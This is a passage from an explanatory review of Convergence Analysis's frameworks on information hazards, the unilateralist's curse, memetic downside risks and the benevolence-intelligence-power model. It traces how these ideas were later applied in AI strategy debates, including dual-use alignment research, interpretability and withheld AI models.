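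People inside one group cannot easily judge how rare an idea is. A team that keeps up with only its own corner of a field may think an idea is rarer than it is, especially when companies keep their methods private. People can also easily make the opposite mistake and assume an idea is common knowledge because all their colleagues discuss it. A comment under the post quoted a 2017 podcast in which the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch recalled friends who, around 2010, were sure that nobody in government would recognise the importance of superintelligence within a decade. Critch was later surprised to see Barack Obama discuss it in an interview.

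The test is hard to apply to attention hazards, because they involve facts that are already public. In the post's example, someone who warns national security officials about a technology that appears in academic journals may give them the idea of turning it into a weapon. If rarity means how few people know about the technology, someone using the test could fail to consider whether to speak. The test works better if they ask how rare the information is among people who might act on it.

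### Letting other people decide

The advice was for individuals, and two comments suggested ways to involve others. One recommended borrowing secrecy practices from governments, which use operational security to protect plans that lose their value to an adversary once the activity is over, and classification to protect information that stays dangerous. The full system is too burdensome for a group much smaller than the Manhattan Project, but a small group could have one person assign levels of secrecy, with a fixed procedure for each level. Researchers would not have to work out the rules each time, and the person most excited about a result would no longer decide how secret to keep it.

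The other comment quoted Critch's proposal to treat a dangerous idea like a new software feature, which engineers release to a few users first in case it crashes the network. Critch proposed that someone with such an idea first tell three trusted people who reason well about extinction, let them worry about it for one to three days, and then slowly tell more people until the idea is clearly safe or somebody has a plan for managing it. Critch wanted people to do this even if the chance of disaster seemed small. If 100 people each release an idea with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one idea causes it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

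A wider circle also adds risk, because each new member can leak the idea. Critch's procedure therefore works best if the members agree beforehand that none of them will publish alone. This agreement addresses a problem that Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse.

The EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* describes a situation in which many well-meaning people can each cause something harmful without knowing that it is harmful. The harm becomes more likely as more of them act on their own judgement. One of its examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Suppose five teams make the same dangerous discovery, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. With 20 teams it is 88 per cent. If the five teams decided by majority vote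 instead, at least three would have to be wrong for the discovery to be published, which has a probability of just under 1 per cent.

The curse can also make the rarity test misleading. Each of the five teams may learn that the others have the result and conclude that it is no longer rare, so publishing would do little harm, even though all five have kept it secret from everyone else. The harm depends on how soon someone will make the result public rather than on how many people have found it.

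Armstrong (2016) argued that the curse is worse for very unlikely disasters. There is little data on them, so estimates depend heavily on each person's model and vary widely. In the example, more disagreement could mean that one of the five teams is much more optimistic than the rest.

Convergence's main post mentions the curse only in passing. In 2020, Aird said the group would soon publish a post on five possible causes of too little caution about information hazards and five of too much. A discussion of the curse would have fit naturally there, but that post is not in the list of later posts that link to *What are information hazards?*. Aird collected sources on the curse and later added them to the EA Forum entry as further reading.

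Others have since questioned how serious the curse is. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the central result assumes that people are irrational in a particular way. A team's decision to publish only makes a difference if every other team holds back, so a rational team should ask what the others' silence would imply about the danger. Rational and altruistic people may still make the mistake, and they can do far better with a method such as majority voting. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and notes that people often bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. The warning is fair, because requiring everyone to agree would let the most fearful team suppress a useful result. A majority vote avoids both extremes, but the teams must first know about one another, and secrecy makes that less likely.

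### How ideas change as they spread

All of this assumes that ideas reach other people more or less intact. On 25 February, Convergence Analysis turned to ideas that do harm because they change as they spread. *Memetic downside risks*, which Aird based on an earlier post by Gómez Emilsson and Shovelain, defines these as risks of unintended harm from how ideas evolve. Ideas evolve because people copy them imperfectly and some versions spread better than others. They may be true, false or, like plans, neither. A distorted medical claim may therefore pose a memetic downside risk without being an information hazard. Conversely, giving someone an accurate weapon design that they will use is an information hazard even if the design never changes or spreads further.

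The post describes four directions in which ideas often evolve:

| Direction | Why such versions spread | How they might do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | They are easier to remember and explain | People lose the qualifications that made the idea sound |
| Salience | They stand out, often because they are frightening | Newspapers turn a careful warning about AI into a prediction of extinction, and people take the field less seriously |
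| Usefulness | People want to keep and share what works | Better research methods also speed up dangerous technologies |
| Perceived usefulness | They appear to work better than they do | A tentative cancer result becomes a cure and draws money from better treatments |

Ideas also change at random, like the message in a game of telephone, and chance partly affects which versions survive. Convergence expected most random changes to make ideas worse, since there are usually more ways to spoil an idea than to improve it, but thought the harm would typically be small.

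Its main example was earning to give, or seeking a higher income in order to donate more. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours popularised the idea but thought only a minority of people should follow it. It nevertheless became known "primarily as the people who advocate for earning to give", and believed this had put off people who would otherwise have been interested. Convergence attributed this to simplified versions of the idea displacing the original because they were more memorable and more attractive to the media. This is plausible, but a simpler possible explanation is that an organisation can become known for one striking idea among many even if everyone repeats that idea accurately.

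Convergence recommended a similar test for ideas that people might distort, advising careful thought if the idea could have a large effect and isn't already well known. It also pointed to the Centre for Effective Altruism's preference for faithful methods of communication, such as academic publications and local conversations, over mass media and heated arguments on Twitter. This is good advice for a subtle argument, but it can be wrong for a dangerous recipe, because an academic paper preserves details that a careless retelling would lose. Someone with such information should worry first about who receives it.

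Convergence admitted that many of its claims were speculative and asked for evidence on how often ideas evolve in each direction, and how often this does harm. Without such evidence, the four directions can explain opposite changes. If an idea gets simpler, that fits the first direction, and if it gets more complicated, someone can say it became more useful. The post would be easier to test if it predicted which pressure is stronger in which circumstances.

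The name "memetic downside risks" was a compromise. Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson had used "meme hazard" in 2019 for any harmful idea, true or false. Then Ray (2020), in *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology*, proposed "memetic hazard" for information that harms the person who knows it. Aird objected that the phrase sounded more like a name for harm from ideas that spread and evolve, and Ray switched to "cognitohazard", a word from the SCP Foundation, a fiction project. But Will Bradshaw, who was also working on information hazards, replied that "memetic hazard" already had an established meaning close to Ray's, and that giving it a new one would cause confusion like that between the Council of Europe, the European Council and the Council of the European Union. He also doubted that the wider category needed a name, since everyone knows that falsehoods can do harm. Aird accepted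 much of this but still wanted a term that conveyed mutation and selection, and he thought Bradshaw's suggestion, "communication hazard", did not do this well enough.

Confusion over the term "information hazard" continued. *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* later proposed "exfohazard" for information that endangers people other than the knower. Ray replied that a new word seemed unnecessary and that "cognitohazard" had not caught on either.

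## Whom to help, and how the frameworks have fared in AI strategy, July 2020 to 2026

A technology or a piece of information usually does good or harm through the people who use it, so anyone trying to steer either must often decide whom to help. Aird and Shovelain (2020), in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*, proposed judging an action by how it changes those three traits in the people, companies or governments it affects. They called this the BIP framework.

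Benevolence, in their sense, is how well an actor's moral beliefs or values fit the goal of improving the long-term future. Intelligence covers the intellectual abilities and factual beliefs that help an actor make and carry out plans that fit its own values, so even a dictator with bad values can be highly intelligent. Power is anything non-intellectual that helps an actor carry out plans, such as money, political office, persuasiveness or force. Suppose two donors care equally about future generations, but one funds work on existential risk and the other funds campaigns against nuclear power. Aird and Shovelain used such campaigns as an example of a misguided plan, and they would call the donors equally benevolent and attribute the difference to intelligence.

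Convergence's researchers thought that making an actor more benevolent would very rarely do harm. More intelligence is usually good, because a well-meaning actor may realise that its plan is bad, but it also helps a malicious actor do more damage. Power is the riskiest to increase because it mostly helps an actor carry out the plan it already has. With more money, the anti-nuclear donor would fund more campaigns, whereas better information might change the donor's mind. The distinction is imperfect, since a foundation can use its money to hire analysts who improve its plans.

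Aird and Shovelain illustrated this with coloured graphs and gave no formula, but an invented one reproduces most of it. Let an actor's effect on the future be

V = P × (B × I − 6),

where P is power and I is intelligence, neither of them below zero, and B is benevolence, which is negative for an actor who wants to do harm. The 6 stands for the accidents and mistakes that come with using power at all. For an actor with one unit of power, one more unit of each trait changes V as follows:

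| Actor | More benevolence | More intelligence | More power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning and well informed (B = 2, I = 4) | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Well-meaning but misinformed (B = 2, I = 2) | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Ill-meaning and misinformed (B = −2, I = 2) | +2 | −2 | −10 |
| Ill-meaning and well informed (B = −2, I = 4) | +4 | −2 | −14 |

More benevolence helps in every row. More intelligence helps only if B is above zero, and more power helps only if B × I is above 6. In the framework, too, increasing intelligence is worthwhile only above a minimum level of benevolence, and increasing power only above a minimum combination of benevolence and intelligence.

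The table also casts doubt on one of the nine implications Aird and Shovelain listed. They suggested that, below the threshold for power, extra power tends to do more harm when the actor is more intelligent. This is true of the ill-meaning actors, for whom the harm grows from 10 to 14. But a well-meaning actor who becomes better informed gets closer to a good plan, so extra power becomes less harmful and eventually helpful.

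Benevolence may also be less safe to increase than they thought. The unilateralist's curse arises among well-meaning people, and a scientist who starts to care about the far future may take up a risky project that an indifferent colleague would not.

### Finding the thresholds

Aird and Shovelain applied the framework to policymakers. Telling policymakers about emerging technologies increases their intelligence, which is probably good if they want to benefit all countries and generations, but may be bad if they are nationalistic or short-sighted. Helping them win office increases their power, which is safe only if they have both good intentions and sound beliefs. A candidate who wants to benefit everyone and understands the risks of new technology is therefore a good person to support. If a candidate has equally good intentions but believes that the way to benefit everyone is to speed up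 technology as much as possible, it would be better to brief them than to donate to their campaign.

Their example about AI was more tentative. If faster AI development increases existential risk, then scholarships for AI researchers in general, or help for AI start-ups in general, might do harm. A funder could instead favour applicants who have shown that they care about the long-term future. But the framework doesn't help settle whether faster development increases the risk, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about which researchers are misguided.

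Aird and Shovelain said they did not know where the thresholds were, but thought it useful just to recognise that they probably exist. They also expected the thresholds to depend on the kind of help. It might be safe to teach a merely self-interested military about global priorities, but not about biotechnology. This is sensible, but a funder then needs a different threshold for each kind of help and has no scale for measuring the recipient. Applicants for money also have a reason to seem more benevolent than they are.

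One reader asked how easy each trait is to change, and suspected that benevolence was the hardest. Aird thought the question was important and recommended considering it alongside the framework. He expected ease of change to vary widely even within a trait. For example, teaching someone specific facts about existential risks is probably easier than improving their critical thinking in general. Increasing the safest trait may therefore not be the best use of money.

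### Choosing tools instead of people

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on existential risk, was concerned that "power" usually suggests something people can use for any purpose, whereas many resources are more useful for some purposes than others. For example, norms of reproducible science give prestige to scientists who get real results, but make it harder for them to use that prestige to promote bogus ones. Democracy gives power to people who can win elections, but makes them depend on public approval. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, may gain a lot of influence over donors, but it could not direct most of them to a charity that had failed in good trials.

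Shulman thought altruists should give special weight to tools that favour correct views, such as science, debate and betting. Stefan Schubert, another commenter, concluded that one can create institutions that help anyone do good, instead of giving flexible power to people who seem good and wise.

Aird agreed but said the definitions technically allowed for this. They define power as whatever helps an actor carry out its plans, so a tool that works better for good plans gives more power to good actors. He conceded that the post had not made this clear, added footnotes, and said it may often be more useful to look at the tool than at the people who will receive it. Kristoffersson added the subject to Convergence's list of topics to develop.

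Aird successfully defends the definition but concedes Shulman's practical point. Someone who supports reproducible science does not need to know which scientists are above a threshold, which is a great advantage when nobody can locate that threshold. But they do need to know that the tool favours good aims, which is not always obvious. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that methods for preventing AI models from producing harmful output are also useful for censorship and manipulation. A technique that makes a model follow its owner's rules can do good or harm, depending on the owner.

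### Stopping a technology or getting there first

People sometimes justify building a dangerous technology by arguing that it is better for careful people to control it. In 2021 Aird wrote a short note on whether to try to stop a technology or to develop it first and shape its use. He wrote it in ten minutes and warned that it covered the question only superficially. Aird's *Collection of everything I know of that explicitly uses the terms differential progress* lists the note under his own name, so it should not count as Convergence's work.

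Aird did not think either strategy was almost always better. He suggested asking whether an action makes the technology more likely or brings it sooner, how it changes the technology's design, development and eventual use, and whether it gives the person acting influence over all of these. In his example, a funder considers donating to an AI company that seems as likely to increase existential risk as to reduce it. The donation could still be good if it hardly affects the company's survival or speed but gives a thoughtful person real influence there.

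Both conditions may be hard to meet at once, because a company has the most reason to listen to a funder whose money it needs, and that money is also the most likely to speed up its work.

Shovelain later considered a prominent example of the strategy, the AI company Anthropic, which builds advanced models and also does safety research. In a comment collected in *All of JustinShovelain's Comments + Replies*, he agreed that Anthropic's contribution to safety, compared with a world without the company, probably did not offset its contribution to the AI race. He thought the company had more options than it seemed to realise, such as spending 30 per cent of its funds on safety research. He did not estimate either contribution, so the comment does little to support his judgement.

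### Who used Convergence's work

The clearest reuse of the BIP framework was in 2021 research on how to evaluate a possible world government. It kept the three factors, renaming intelligence "competence", and added stability (how well a government keeps its values and abilities) and scope (how much of civilisation it controls). The additions are useful because a benevolent government could do great harm if its successors had different values. But the research also suggested that a government that treats people poorly might count as somewhat benevolent if its existence ended dangerous competition between states. This judges benevolence by results, whereas Aird and Shovelain used the term to refer to values. Aird gave feedback on the research, so it isn't evidence that the framework had spread far from its authors.

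The 2015 ratio model came up again in 2023, when safety researchers were debating reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its output. Safety researchers had developed the method, but it also made AI products more useful. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* (2023) argues that such work both improves safety and speeds up AI, so people should compare the two effects instead of labelling the work as one or the other. The post does not cite Gooen and Shovelain, but Shovelain supplied the link in a comment.

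Charlie Steiner, who was writing about the same problem, thanked Shovelain for the links. Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) compares research to a technology tree in a video game, where each discovery unlocks others. Some branches lead to safe superintelligence and others to dangerous superintelligence, and the hastiest researchers will build whichever becomes available first. Whether a discovery is good depends on what it unlocks and what everyone else is likely to do with it.

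When Shovelain linked to the Convergence models again, Steiner replied that the tree was largely a reaction to pictures like them. Steiner thought a ratio or a pair of distances summarised the results of decisions about research but did not help explain the reasoning. The models therefore influenced later work by prompting a replacement. Shovelain accepted that an underlying causal structure determines the ratios and that a tree can capture part of it.

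Steiner also gave a reason to doubt nathanhb's view that safety researchers barely affect when dangerous AI arrives. About 50 papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022 dealt with robustness, or how well AI copes with unusual inputs, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of the conference's work on the subject. Few of those papers were written with very advanced AI in mind. Steiner guessed that a safety researcher working on robustness was effectively one of about ten people, not one of hundreds of thousands. The estimate is rough, but it shows that a large industry can contain very small fields.

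Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues gave Bostrom's principle an academic treatment in *Differential technology development* (2022), distinguishing three kinds of technology that governments might advance to reduce the risk from another technology. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, defensive technologies protect against it without changing it, and substitutes, such as low-emission energy in place of fossil fuels, provide similar benefits with less risk. Shovelain's concept of safety regulators does not clearly separate safety technologies from defensive ones, and his rule barely addresses substitutes, except that it allows developers to choose a different capacity.

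When they announced the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues thanked Aird for discussion and comments, and said they had considered the name "differential progress". But they presented their principle as an adaptation of Bostrom's. Vitalik Buterin's "d/acc", which calls for speeding up defensive technologies in particular, is also best treated as a parallel, because Bostrom's principle is enough to explain the resemblance.

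Convergence itself turned more towards AI. Shovelain's posts in 2023 covered human oversight, safety tests for AI models and ways to contain a superintelligence. In 2025 he wrote about whether deliberately limited AI is viable and about the case against assuming an AI arms race.

### Withholding results and models

*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (McKernon and Shovelain, 2023) applied Convergence's worry about leakage to research on what happens inside AI models, which may help people make a model more capable as well as safe. McKernon and Shovelain thought it safer to study a model's values than its plans, and safer to produce explanations for humans than for AI systems, which might use them to improve themselves. They also suggested sharing some results only with selected people. Two later surveys of AI safety research, published in 2023 and 2024, link to the post.

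One of its examples shows how hard it is to judge potency in advance. Anthropic had published work on induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in a text, and two papers on improving AI capabilities later cited this work as a core motivation. To catch this risk with Aird and Shovelain's test, the researchers would have had to foresee those uses before publishing. Another example, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper on how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power, is less convincing. The paper did lead to a better model, but its finding came from training many models of different sizes, not from studying their internal workings.

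Steiner doubted that secrecy was often worthwhile. Steiner thought researchers should mostly avoid producing results that would be bad for others to know, though they may have good reason for secrecy if they learn something surprising along the way. Steiner also thought that secrets lose their value quickly. A reader added that secrecy could leave safety researchers unaware of where AI is heading while everyone else discusses it openly.

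In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and chose not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first.

Aird and Shovelain's test would probably have called for careful thought, because the model was potent and few others had anything like it. Their list of responses includes both sharing with only some people and developing countermeasures, but the test would not have shown that this was better than a public release. Concentrating on rarity could also have been misleading. Suppose, hypothetically, that competitors were six months from building a similar model. A six-month delay would prevent most of the harm if the organisations could fix most of the serious flaws in that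 time, but a focus on rarity might make the delay seem hardly worthwhile. This suggests that whether defenders can finish before others catch up matters more than rarity alone, which is Bostrom's point about the order in which technologies arrive.

A model's developer can also monitor customers and withdraw their access, which isn't possible with a published fact. Aird and Shovelain's warning that information is hard to take back applies more strongly to the trained model's files and the methods used to make it than to customer access.

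### Whether slowing AI meets more resistance

Aird suggested in 2020 that people resist attempts to slow a technology more than attempts to make it safer. Competition gives AI companies a reason to do this, because a company can hire more safety researchers whatever its rivals do, but may fall behind if it slows down alone. It is less clear that the general public would resist a slowdown.

*Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that most people would hardly notice a ban on AI research and development, because they could keep their current AI tools and work on new medicines could continue. If so, resistance would come mainly from the companies and investors with the most to lose, and a ban could be popular but still very hard to pass. The argument is stronger for people who want little more from AI than they already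 have than for those who hope that more capable systems will cure their diseases.
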